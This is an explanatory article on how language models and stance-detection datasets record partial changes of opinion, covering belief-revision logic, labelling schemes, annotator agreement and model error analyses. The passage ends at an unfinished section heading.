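# How language models represent partial changes of mind

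## What is a partial change of mind, and how can a record of it go wrong?

A partial change of mind revises an opinion without reversing it. For example, someone who fully supported a policy might hear a good objection and still support it, but less firmly or with a condition. Someone else writing down that person's opinion can easily leave out the change.

That someone else is increasingly a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations use language models to label opinions in social media posts, summarise discussions and sort replies to public consultations. Chatbots with a memory keep notes on what their users think. Researchers have models act as survey respondents or draft statements a group might agree on. These tasks all shorten or simplify people's views, and a partial change of mind can end up recorded as no change or as a complete reversal.

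A stance is a person's position for or against a stated target, such as a policy or a claim. The target has to be exact, because one person can hold different stances on "a carbon tax" and "a carbon tax that returns the money to households". Stance strength is how firmly the person holds the stance, on a scale such as 0 to 100. A qualification is a condition, exception, concession or expression of doubt that limits the stance. A partial revision changes a view's strength, scope, conditions or reasons without reversing it, whereas a stance flip moves the person from one side to the other.

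Take a resident who wants her city to close its centre to cars. She could revise that view in at least five ways and still want the closure:

- Lower confidence: "I still think closing the centre is right, but I'm less sure than I was."
- Narrower scope: "Close the shopping streets, though not the whole centre."
- A new condition: "Close it, provided the buses run until midnight."
- A conceded sub-claim: "The shopkeepers are right that some of them will lose trade, and I would close it anyway."
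- The same conclusion for new reasons: "I no longer think it will do much for the air, but it will make the streets safer, so close it."

Real revisions mix these changes. A partial revision can also increase the strength of a view, as when someone becomes surer of it. The line between a partial revision and a stance flip is not always sharp. If the resident would accept the closure only if no shop lost a single customer, she has in practice switched to opposing it.

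How much a concession changes a person's view depends on how much the view rested on the conceded point. Studies of fact-checking find that corrections reliably change people's factual beliefs but barely change their attitudes. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) attributes this to which facts are corrected. In experiments with two large online samples, the researchers used a language model to elicit the belief that each participant described as central to an attitude, then randomly assigned participants to read an argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect was still present a week later. Arguments against the central belief changed the attitude itself more and for longer. If a summary mentions a concession without explaining its role in the person's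 reasoning, the reader therefore can't tell whether the person's view has changed at all.

### A worked example: the carbon tax

Suppose a woman supports a national carbon tax and rates her support at 85 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). A friend then persuades her that the tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. She lowers her rating by 25 points to 60, and she now wants the government to pay the revenue back as rebates. She has conceded a sub-claim and added a condition, but she is still in favour of the tax. Three simple ways of recording her view would give three different accounts of how it changed.

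| Way of recording | Before | After | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, with a cut at 50 | Support | Support | Missed change |
| Three labels, with cuts at 33 and 67 | Support | Neutral | False neutral, and with it an overstated change |
| A careless summary: "She used to back the carbon tax and now rejects it" | Support | Oppose | Overstated change, as a stance flip |

A missed change occurs when the record shows no change although the person partly revised their view. An overstated change occurs when the record makes a partial revision larger than it was, at the extreme a stance flip. A false neutral occurs when the record gives a qualified stance as neutral or as no stance. Missed and overstated changes come from comparing two moments, but a false neutral can occur in a record of a single moment. Someone who has always stood at 60 and always wanted rebates gets the same wrong label.

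The errors also have different causes. The error in the careless summary comes from misreading what the woman said. A model that applied either set of labels perfectly would still make the error, because the cuts can't show the move from 85 to 60 as a partial change. Cuts also distort the size of a change. With a single cut at 50, a fall from 100 to 51 isn't recorded, while a drift from 51 to 49 counts as a stance flip.

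Keeping the number solves part of this problem. "From 85 to 60" preserves the side and strength of the view but omits the rebates. A score of 60 might come from a person who mildly favours any carbon tax, or from one who strongly favours a tax with rebates and would vote against a tax without them. This kind of loss is called flattening, in which the strength or qualifications of a view disappear when someone labels it, summarises it or combines it with others.

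### Belief as acceptance and belief as degree

Philosophers and logicians represent belief in two main ways. In the first, belief is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists three attitudes a person can then take toward a sentence: believing it, believing its negation, or suspending judgement. In the second, belief comes in degrees, typically probabilities between 0 and 1, so someone can be more confident that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that Vienna has more people than Budapest.

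A fall in confidence from 0.85 to 0.60 is an ordinary change in a theory of degrees, but an all-or-nothing theory has to count it as either no change or a move into suspended judgement. One long-standing proposal connects the two accounts with a threshold, so that a person fully believes any claim she is confident enough about. If the threshold is 0.8, the fall takes her from full belief to suspended judgement, but if it is 0.55, she still fully believes the claim. The two sets of labels in the carbon tax example work the same way. The parallel is imperfect because a degree of belief attaches to a claim that is true or false, while a score for supporting a policy combines how good the person thinks the policy is with how sure she is of that.

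The dominant formal theory of belief change belongs to the all-or-nothing family. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, a set of sentences K stands for everything a person is committed to believing, including whatever follows logically from the rest. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes the sentence p. Expansion, K + p, adds p together with its consequences. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the set consistent, by removing the negation of p before p goes in:

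K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

These rules do let a person change part of a view. If the carbon tax supporter believed that the tax spares the poor and now learns that it does not, she replaces that sentence with its negation and may keep everything else, including her support for the tax. But she cannot accept only part of what she is told. AGM's Success postulate requires that K ∗ p always contain p. Suppose her friend had told her that the tax hits poor households hardest (p) and that it does nothing to cut emissions (q). The remark is a single input, "p and q", so Success requires her to accept both claims. A real listener might accept the claim about poor households and reject the one about emissions.

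Logicians have built extensions that drop Success, and the one that fits this case is selective revision. A function f first replaces the input with a weaker sentence that follows from it, and ordinary revision then works on the weaker sentence:

K ∘ (p and q) = K ∗ f(p and q)

If f keeps only p, the supporter concedes only the sub-claim. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, extend the idea to cases where the news is that the world has changed, rather than that the person was wrong about it. They object that existing models of these cases treat the input as an "indivisible whole". In their example, a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can still move it, and a theory should be able to represent the half of the instruction that succeeds.

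Partial acceptance handles conceded sub-claims, but the other kinds of partial revision need other tools. AGM has no degrees of confidence, although it can rank beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how reluctant the person should be to give each one up. A view of the form "if there are rebates, then I support the tax" needs conditional sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the effects of adding those to the formal language as drastic. The standard version also leaves out reasons. As the encyclopedia points out, nobody can tell from a belief set whether one belief in it is a reason for another. A belief set could therefore record that the resident in the earlier example stopped expecting cleaner air, but not that cleaner air had been her reason for closing the centre.

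### Reversals and smaller changes in human data

How much this matters depends on how often people change their minds only partly. To find out, researchers have to measure which side a person takes separately from how firmly they take it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment that did this with 304 adults in the United States. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion, the latter from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100, read an AI-generated message, and set the slider again. The slider would not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side.

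Every participant saw all six versions of the messages, which combined two levels of detail with three tones (hedged, neutral or emphatic). The more detailed messages had more sources, facts and statistics. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants did not know that. On the opinions, it supported the participant's initial view half the time and opposed it the other half.

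Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from every answer, so the sign shows which side a person is on and the distance from zero shows how strongly they hold that view. A *belief switch* occurs when the sign changes. *Belief shift* is a × (after − before), where a is +1 if the message supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it, so a positive number means movement toward the AI's position. If the carbon tax supporter had taken part and the AI had made her friend's argument, her score would have gone from +35 to +10. Her belief shift would have been −1 × (10 − 35) = 25 points, with no belief switch.

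The responses fell into five groups:

| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Flip: the person crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement: the AI agreed, and the person became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening: the AI disagreed, and the person became less sure but stayed put | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | 22.1% |
| Deviation: the person moved away from the AI's stance | 19.3% |

Reinforcement and weakening together make up 37.7% of responses. In all of these, the person moved toward the AI without crossing the midpoint, so a record with only two labels would show no change. Among participants who moved toward an AI that disagreed with them, however, flips outnumbered weakenings by more than two to one. The study's design probably explains some of this. Half the items were factual claims chosen to be outside common knowledge, on which the AI gave the correct answer, and people give up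 guesses easily. Undecided people also had to pick a side because they could not choose the midpoint, and they could then switch sides by moving the slider a few points.

Some of the deviations were misunderstandings. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials. When Wu and colleagues sorted the responses by the stance participants thought they had read, deviations fell from 19.3% to 12.2% and flips rose to 23.6%. People made these errors on a plain for-or-against question, so perfection may be too much to expect from a model on harder material.

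The AI's tone affected the two measures differently. Hedged messages moved people 10.6 points toward the AI on average, neutral ones 15.6 and emphatic ones 13.2. Neutral wording also roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedging, but emphatic wording did not reliably raise them. Wu and colleagues write that highly confident messages shift beliefs but bring about fewer reversals. Their regressions support the narrower claim that emphatic messages shifted beliefs more than hedged ones did without moving significantly more people across the midpoint. An experimenter who counted only switches would have concluded that an emphatic tone makes no difference compared with hedging.

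The slider measures one kind of partial revision, a change in strength. If a participant came to agree only under a new condition, or kept her answer for a different reason, the slider did not record it. The messages were written in advance, so nobody could argue back, and there was no follow-up to see whether the changes lasted.

*Artificial Influence?* comes closer to a real conversation. It covers 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief and talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. Their certainty fell on average, whether they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or another respondent, and 29% switched to the accurate counterpart of their belief. Reporting only the switches would leave out anyone who became less certain without switching, and the average fall in certainty doesn't show how many people did that.

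Changes of policy attitude can be far smaller than any of this. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) randomly assigned 1,011 people either to a control group or to study a large set of facts for and against gun control, which they were paid a modest amount to learn. The facts made attitudes more moderate. The supplementary material reports the effect on a seven-point policy question. Compared with everyone else, people who completed the lessons had moved about 0.15 points toward the opposing side immediately afterwards, which could be chance (p = .086), and about 0.27 points a month later (p = .008).

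Changes in other parts of the same view did not last as well. Right after the lessons, participants had also changed their judgements of which side of the debate was more right and what the evidence implied for policy. A month later, the effect on the first judgement was no longer statistically significant and the effect on the second had almost disappeared, while the shift in policy attitude remained. If participants had been asked only about the evidence, they would have seemed to be back where they started.

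A quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is also far too small a change for coarse labels to detect. For some analyses, Stagnaro and Amsalem sorted participants' starting attitudes into three groups: 590 people for gun control, 336 against and 85 in between. But they measured change on the full scale, which was necessary because a participant who moves from "strongly support" to "somewhat support" has shifted two points, several times the average effect, and is still in the group for gun control.

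## Do the labels used in stance detection leave room for a partial change?

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author is for or against a given target. Researchers use it to follow public opinion in collections of posts too large to read, and they increasingly use language models to do the labelling. They have to choose the labels in advance, usually "for", "against" and "neither", which have the same limits as the labels in the carbon tax example.

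Those three options became familiar through a competition described in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016). The organisers collected tweets about six targets, including Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion, and asked at least eight people about each tweet. The annotators could answer that the author supported the target, opposed it or was neutral towards it, or that the tweet gave no clue. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral, so the organisers merged the last two answers into a single label, "neither".

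The two merged answers meant different things. In the full questionnaire, printed in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), annotators could choose "neutral" only if something in the tweet suggested neutrality, as in "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." A tweet that just took no side belonged under "no clue". After the merger, an author who saw both good and bad in Clinton got the same label as one who had revealed no opinion of her.

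On average, 73.1% of annotators gave the majority answer for a tweet. The competition's organisers kept only tweets on which at least 60% agreed, which excluded 28% of the tweets and raised the average to 81.85%. They suggest that some of the difficult tweets were vague or ungrammatical and that some annotators did poor work. Annotators could also have disagreed about tweets by hesitant supporters, but neither paper sorts the excluded tweets by cause.

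*Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares more than 40 datasets, still introduces the task with the labels favor, against and none. These labels are often added up across many posts to measure public opinion, as *Capturing Stance Dynamics in Social Media* (Alkhalifa and Zubiaga, 2021) explains. If every supporter of a policy became less sure of it but still supported it, the total would not change. Alkhalifa and Zubiaga also tie the stability of a stance to its polarity, meaning the side it is on, so the carbon tax supporter who fell from 85 to 60 would count as having a stable stance.

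### What ends up in the neutral label

The third label has to hold everything that is not clearly for or against. Five people writing about a carbon tax could all end up there:

| What the person writes | What the person thinks |
|---|---|
| "It would cut emissions, and it would ruin people like my parents." | Ambivalent, with strong reasons on both sides |
| "I haven't made up my mind yet." | Undecided |
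| "I'd vote for it if households got the money back." | In favour, on a condition |
| "I don't care either way." | Indifferent |
| "Parliament votes on it on Thursday." | No view given |

Studies differ in which of these they group under one label. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, has a single label for "neutral/unclear/mixed". In *Investigating User Radicalization*, Sakketou, Lahnala and colleagues (2022) began with a separate neutral label but dropped it because their annotators kept confusing neutral posts with posts that revealed no stance. Its replacement, "stance not inferrable", also covers questions, irrelevant posts and posts nobody could understand. None of these definitions mentions the conditional supporter, so one annotator might reasonably label her a supporter and another might label her mixed.

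The neutral label can hide a change. Someone who goes from undecided to "yes, if there are rebates" has changed her view a good deal, but she may be labeled neutral both times. The second label would be a false neutral, because she now has a conditional stance.

Human annotators disagree most about this boundary. In *Beyond Polarization*, four graduate students labelled 40 statements and all agreed on only 15. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.397, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.558 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that penalises disagreements between "support" and "oppose" more than those between either label and the middle one. The higher alpha indicates that most disagreements involved the middle label. Ambivalent statements, sarcasm and jargon were also main sources of the remaining disagreements among three researchers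 who labelled 644 dialogue segments for *AlignSurvey* (2025).

### How StanceFlip records a change

Most stance datasets label each text separately, so they can't show a change at all unless someone links several texts by the same author. StanceFlip, a benchmark from July 2026, follows each speaker through a conversation. Chai, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *StanceFlip*, fix one debatable proposition per dialogue and put every speaker in one of four states at each turn: Support, Neutral, Oppose or Unknown. Three rules govern the moves between them:

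- Establishment: a speaker goes from Unknown to a first stance. This doesn't count as a flip.
- Persistence: a stance stays in place until the speaker explicitly updates it. Off-topic remarks inherit the previous label.
- Flip: a speaker changes from one clear stance to another, for example from Support to Oppose.

The formal condition for a flip is broader than that last example suggests. With st for the stance at turn t, a flip occurs when

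st(t) ≠ st(t−1), and both are Support, Neutral or Oppose.

A move from Support to Neutral therefore counts as a flip, although it may only be a partial revision.

Suppose the carbon tax supporter opens a conversation with "We need this tax", which establishes Support. Her friend then objects that the tax hits poor households hardest. Her reply could go into the record in several ways:

| Her reply | Label | Flip? | Error |
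|---|---|---|---|
| "True, and I'm less sure now, but I'd still back it." | Support | No | Missed change |
| The same reply, labelled more strictly | Neutral | Yes | False neutral and overstated change |
| "Hm, I hadn't thought of that." | Support, inherited | No | Missed change, if she is having doubts |
| "Then I'm against it." | Oppose | Yes | None |

A reader of the full record could tell the second row from the fourth by the labels Neutral and Oppose, but a count of flips would be the same for both.

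The labelling instructions favour the "no flip" rows. To screen out temporary hesitation, Chai and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the first round of labelling, to leave the stance unchanged after a filler, a question or an "ambiguous remark". This is sensible, since people often hesitate without changing their minds, but a real loss of confidence can sound exactly the same. An earlier prompt in the same pipeline, used to find turns where an image or a sound could be added to the dialogue, gives "concession" as an example of a stance shift. A concession could therefore qualify a turn as a turning point without changing the stance label.

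ConStaFF, the system that Chai and colleagues trained on the benchmark, could make the opposite error. One of its instructions is to choose Support or Oppose "only when the opinion is clear" and otherwise Neutral or Unknown. If ConStaFF followed this instruction closely, it would label a supporter who began to hedge as Neutral, and the change from Support to Neutral meets the formal condition for a flip. Another instruction is to report a flip only when the evidence supports a "substantive change", so the result depends on which instruction the model gives more weight.

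How Chai and colleagues built the dataset also affects which changes it contains. They took dialogues of three to seven turns from three existing collections and kept only those that GPT-4o scored above 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much opinion or debate they contained. The pipeline then added images, memes, sounds and video clips, and GPT-4o labelled every turn. A "stance confidence gate" required GPT-4o to rate its own confidence at 0.9 or higher. Seventeen postgraduate students then checked the whole dataset by hand. They discarded any sample whose flip remained ambiguous after discussion or had no clear cause.

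That last step removed unclear changes by design. The confidence gate may have removed others before they reached the students, because a model is probably less confident about "I suppose I'd still back it" than about "I'm against it". This is an inference, since Chai and colleagues present the gate as a way to make labels match their explanations and don't report what it filtered out.

The finished benchmark has 7,710 dialogues with 37,836 turns, and about half of the dialogues are in English and half in Chinese. Its "flip density" is 20.3% overall, with 23.99% in English and 16.53% in Chinese. Chai and colleagues don't define the term, but the overall figure is the average of the two languages weighted by number of dialogues, which suggests that about a fifth of dialogues contain a flip. The figure doesn't separate moves to Neutral from moves to Oppose, so it can't be used to work out how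 many of these people changed sides.

Two senior annotators relabelled 100 dialogues, about 600 turns, and agreed closely on stance, with a kappa of 0.84. The automatic pipeline matched the human labels 86.4% of the time. But the 100 dialogues came from the cleaned dataset, after the students had discarded the ambiguous flips, so the kappa gives little indication of how well annotators would agree on an ordinary conversation in which someone partly gives way.

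In StanceFlip, a partial revision could be recorded only in the written rationale for each turn's label, for example that the speaker still supports the tax but now worries about poor households. Anyone who uses only the stance labels or the flips will miss it. Labelling every turn against the same proposition also loses information. If a speaker goes from wanting the whole city centre closed to cars to wanting only the shopping streets closed, what she supports has changed, and no label for the original proposition describes that well.

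### Labels that include strength

One remedy is to record how strong a stance is. Sakketou and colleagues did this in 2022 for 3,526 Reddit posts by 638 people on eight topics, including abortion, guns and nuclear energy. They split "in favor" and "against" into strong and weak, which makes five labels when "stance not inferrable" is included. They reasoned that people tend to change the intensity of a stance rather than its side.

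Their own data partly support this. They followed the 20 users with the most varied labels within single discussion threads, and most went back and forth in intensity but rarely changed sides. Over longer periods, however, users with varied labels often changed sides, some of them repeatedly.

One user's posts about abortion show why that result should be interpreted with care. Five of them are labelled, in order, strongly against, weakly in favour, weakly against, weakly in favour and weakly against, so the labels change side four times. The first "weakly in favour" label belongs to the sentence "I could consider an abortion to save a woman's life." Someone who opposes abortion except when the mother's life is in danger could have written all five posts without changing sides. The annotators labelled an exception as support, which overstated the change. Sakketou and colleagues ask whether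 such swings come from understanding the other side in selected cases, from chance or from noisy annotation.

A label for each post is also different from a record of a person's view. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a stance, which is generally a public statement, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. Two posts by the same person can get different labels because they answer different questions, and the labels don't show whether they do.

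The strength labels are also a problem, because Sakketou and colleagues define strength largely by tone. They count a post as strong if it is passionate, condescending or abusive, or if its author seems adamant, and as weak if its author seems open to discussion. Tone is related to stance strength, but people can express a firm view calmly. The user from the abortion example wrote that "a human fetus is as human as a toddler" and has a right to life, yet the post was labelled "weakly against". Bhattacharya and colleagues list certainty and personal importance as separate properties of an attitude, and tone is an uncertain guide to either.

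A different solution is to give each step of a scale an explicit definition. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests language models for bias when they help people write, has five steps from "only pro" to "only con", with "neutral/ambivalent" in the middle. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, print a similar prompt in full:

| Label | Definition |
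|---|---|
| 1 | Exclusively positive, with no mention of opposing views |
| 2 | Overwhelmingly positive (about 90%), with a small mention of opposing views or some qualifying statement |
| 3 | Neutral, or roughly balanced between pros and cons |
| 4 | Overwhelmingly negative (about 90%), with a small mention of the positive side |
| 5 | Exclusively negative |

(A sixth label is for texts that refuse the task.) This scale can record the carbon tax supporter's concession. If she first gives only arguments for the tax and later adds that it is hard on poor households, her label changes from 1 to 2.

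The scale, though, measures how much of a text is positive, so a fully convinced supporter who is fair to her opponents also gets a 2. The scale has a gap between 2 and 3. A text that is 70% positive isn't one-sided enough for a 2 but leans too far for a 3, which the prompt rules out if there is a "clear tendency". The printed definition of 4 ends with its own example described as a core case of "2", apparently a copying error. Both studies used their scales on texts written by language models, which may be tidier than what people post.

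### The case for three labels

The most important reason to keep three labels is reliability. Sakketou and colleagues' experts reached moderate agreement on the five labels and substantial agreement once strong and weak were merged. Language models show a similar difference when direction and certainty have separate labels. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026) compared the labels that two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5, gave to 1,863 sentences. The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.63 on whether a sentence was positive or negative and 0.53 on how certain the speaker sounded. The paper attributes the difference to the extra interpretation needed to tell a hedged statement from a neutral one. These figures measure only how much the models agree, so they don't show whether either model is right.

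Three labels can work well when the material is clear. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine, two people labelled sentences as favor, against or none and reached a kappa of 0.77. Their agreement with the language model phi-4 was lower, at 0.62 and 0.58.

But raters don't always agree when they have only three labels, as the 0.397 in *Beyond Polarization* shows. Even on a five-level scale, two English-speaking raters in *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reached a kappa of 0.60. The texts differ too much for a direct comparison, since the raters in *Clash of Languages* also read passages written by models. Still, agreement clearly depends on more than the number of labels.

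Merging labels also improves the agreement figure partly by hiding disagreements. If two annotators disagree about whether someone is a strong or a weak supporter, labeling her a supporter removes the dispute from the statistics, but it also removes the information about how strong her support is. The disagreements that remain are more serious, because an error of one step on a three-step scale turns a supporter into a neutral, while on a five-step scale it can turn a strong supporter into a weak one.

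*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared how human annotators and a panel of three language models rated 200 answers written by models. The human consensus and the panel's median were within one point of each other for 95% of the answers, but on the same side of neutral for only 80.5%. Most of the disagreements about side must therefore have been between ratings close to neutral and no more than a point apart. One annotator's ratings were consistent with a habit of choosing neutral whenever an answer hedged or avoided a clear position. That habit would produce false neutrals on any scale with a midpoint.

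Cost is another reason for coarse labels. Sakketou and colleagues first hired crowd workers who had passed a demanding test, but agreement among them was still relatively low. They then compared the workers with experts on around 650 posts and kept the best workers to label the rest. A language model can apply five labels for about the same price as three, so cost is a weaker reason for coarse labels in studies that use a model. Researchers still need people to check the model's labels, and checking the strength of a stance takes more care than checking its direction.

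The last argument for three labels is that results from dozens of datasets are easier to combine if they share the same labels. That is a reason to report three labels, but researchers can collect more detailed ones and merge them afterwards, as Sakketou and colleagues did to compare agreement. If they collect only three, someone has to reread the original texts to separate the undecided, the ambivalent and the conditional supporters who were all labelled "neutral".

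## How well do models read a qualified stance?

Even a good set of labels is of little use if a model misreads the text. Imagine a man who opposes closing the city centre to cars and who now says: "I still oppose it, but the safety argument is stronger than I thought." A reader has to work out several things from that sentence:

- He is against the closure, and "still" implies that he was against it before.
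- The safety argument is an argument for the closure. He never says this outright, but the word "but" signals that it conflicts with his opposition.
- He rates that argument more highly than he used to.
- He leaves open whether he now opposes the closure less firmly. He may have become less sure, or his other reasons may outweigh safety as clearly as before.

If there are only three labels, "against" is correct, though it omits the revision. A summary that said his opposition had weakened would be wrong, because he might still oppose the closure just as firmly.

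### Words that signal a concession

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of inference that "but" requires here, using invented words so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world. In one example, Lucy says, "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks", and the model must answer whether feps are leafy vegetables. They must be, because otherwise her dislike would not count against preferring them. The 17 open models generally beat chance when the linking word marked a cause, such as "because", but stayed at chance when it marked a concession, such as "although". Models trained to reason did best overall but still struggled with concessions.

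The models in that test came from older families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Real debates are also easier than the test because a model can use background knowledge, such as safety being a common reason for keeping cars out, and rarely has to depend on "but" alone. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real things, scores rose considerably, though they rose least for concessions.

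In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took short arguments on 100 controversial topics from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o expand them in the style of Reddit comments. One argument that DC Comics has better characters than Marvel opens by conceding that Marvel "might excel at crafting epic team dynamics". When models had to infer the overall stance of passages that mixed several arguments, one of their systematic failures was misclassifying concessions. A model that mistook the remark about Marvel for the writer's position would wrongly conclude that the writer favors Marvel.

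Both studies show that models can misread concessions. Neither followed anyone whose view had changed, so they only suggest that a model would misread the man's sentence about safety.

### The Jev comparison

In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, with four general-purpose models on two existing datasets. Jev picks an answer from a fixed list of options instead of writing text, which suits a task with three labels. VAST contains English comments from the *New York Times* website, and ZS-CSD contains Chinese conversations from the social network Weibo. In ZS-CSD, models label the last message in a conversation and use the earlier ones as context.

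The prompts included three labels to choose from, "favor", "against" and "neutral", but no worked examples. Neutral meant having no discernible stance, being unrelated or merely informative, or being too ambiguous to label. The prompts didn't include instructions for labeling speakers who concede a point or set a condition.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for both datasets and error counts for ZS-CSD. An F1 score combines the share of texts with a given label that a model finds and how often the model is right when it uses that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

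| Model | Macro-F1, VAST | Macro-F1, ZS-CSD | Favor–against errors | Errors involving neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 462 | 711 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 | 609 |

Jev and GPT-5.6 were nearly tied on VAST, where Jev cost 7 cents to run and GPT-5.6 cost $3.90. On the 2,584 Weibo messages, GPT-5.6 was 15 points ahead, mostly because it rarely confused support with opposition. It made 91% fewer of those errors than Jev, but only 12% fewer errors involving the neutral label. As a result, 95% of GPT-5.6's errors involved that label, compared with 86% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% for Jev.

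*Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ZS-CSD test set, reported that GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 28 on "favor" and 54 on "neutral". GPT-5.6 scored 83 and 59 on the same test set. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but models seem to have become much better at telling which side someone is on and only slightly better at telling whether the person has taken a side.

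These errors affect a qualified view in different ways:

- **Favor–against:** The record puts the person on the wrong side. If an earlier label was correct, it now shows a stance flip that never happened.
- **A stance labelled neutral:** This is a false neutral. The man who still opposes the closure disappears from the count of opponents, and his concession looks as if he had given up his position.
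- **Neutral labelled as a stance:** The model reads too much into the text. An undecided woman who grants one argument for the carbon tax becomes a supporter. If she later does come to support it, on condition that there are rebates, the record shows no change.

Li and colleagues count the last two errors together, but their scores limit how many of GPT-5.6's errors can be false neutrals. In the formula for F1, twice the number of correct "neutral" labels is divided by itself plus the number of errors involving neutral. For GPT-5.6, the result fits 440 correct labels:

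2 × 440 / (2 × 440 + 620) = 0.587

The same calculation gives 742 correct neutral labels for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the test set contains at least 742 neutral messages. GPT-5.6 assigned a side to at least 302 of them, which leaves at most 318 false neutrals. At least about half of its errors involving neutral therefore came from reading a stance into a neutral message.

Ding and colleagues give an example of this error from a smaller model they trained. In a conversation about a genetic diagnosis during pregnancy, one user explained why some parents would still want the child. The annotators labelled the message neutral because the user was only answering a question, but the model treated the explanation as the user's own stance. A model could similarly misread someone who fairly describes the other side's reasons before disagreeing with them.

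It is less clear how many of the errors concern qualified views, because the neutral label in both datasets groups different kinds of comments. In ZS-CSD, it covers comments from people who neither support nor oppose the target as well as comments irrelevant to it. For VAST, Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, asked crowd workers to rate stance on five points and then reduced the ratings to three labels. This produced only 350 neutral examples, so they created thousands more by pairing comments with unrelated topics, such as a comment praising medical websites with the topic "home schoolers". A high score for neutral on VAST therefore mainly shows that a model can tell when a comment is off topic.

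In the comparison, the best general models seldom reversed a stance, and most of their errors were between neutral and one of the two sides. Hedged and conditional views are probably close to neutral, where human annotators also disagree most, but Li and colleagues did not test such texts separately. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts at a time, so the models might do better in other conditions.

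All five models also did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. Li and colleagues suggest that claims may be harder because they can contain negations or conditions. If so, "a carbon tax that returns the money to households" would be a harder target than "a carbon tax", even when the person's own words are clear.

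### How firmly a speaker stands behind a claim

Linguists were grading degrees of belief in text long before anyone used chatbots to do it. They use the term "speaker commitment" for how far a speaker presents something as true. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) describes two collections of annotated text. Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published FactBank, one of the first, in 2009. Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published CommitmentBank in 2019.

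In the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers," the writer is committed to the company having said this, and the company is committed to the claim that it is phasing out the routers. Readers can't tell whether the writer believes the company. FactBank records both points of view, but CommitmentBank records only the writer's. FactBank's labels include degrees such as "probable", so a weaker commitment does not have to be labeled "neutral".

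Separating the two points of view matters whenever a model reports what someone else thinks. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on FactBank. The best F1 was 78.9 for the author's beliefs and only 25.3 for beliefs the author attributed to others. Of the best model's 326 errors on attributed beliefs, only 53 were errors in the degree of belief. In another 123 the model named the wrong source, and in 150 it missed an event or added one. The errors in degree typically made the commitment too strong, as when a model treated the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as true or probable.

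Newer models interpret hedging words well in isolation. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, turn eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave similar numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, so they would read a doubtful speaker as slightly less doubtful.

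Models have more trouble reading a hedge when they have information about the subject of the sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models interpret the same hedge as expressing a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. A model's own answer to a question can therefore distort its estimate of how sure someone else is.

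### When the person's belief is false

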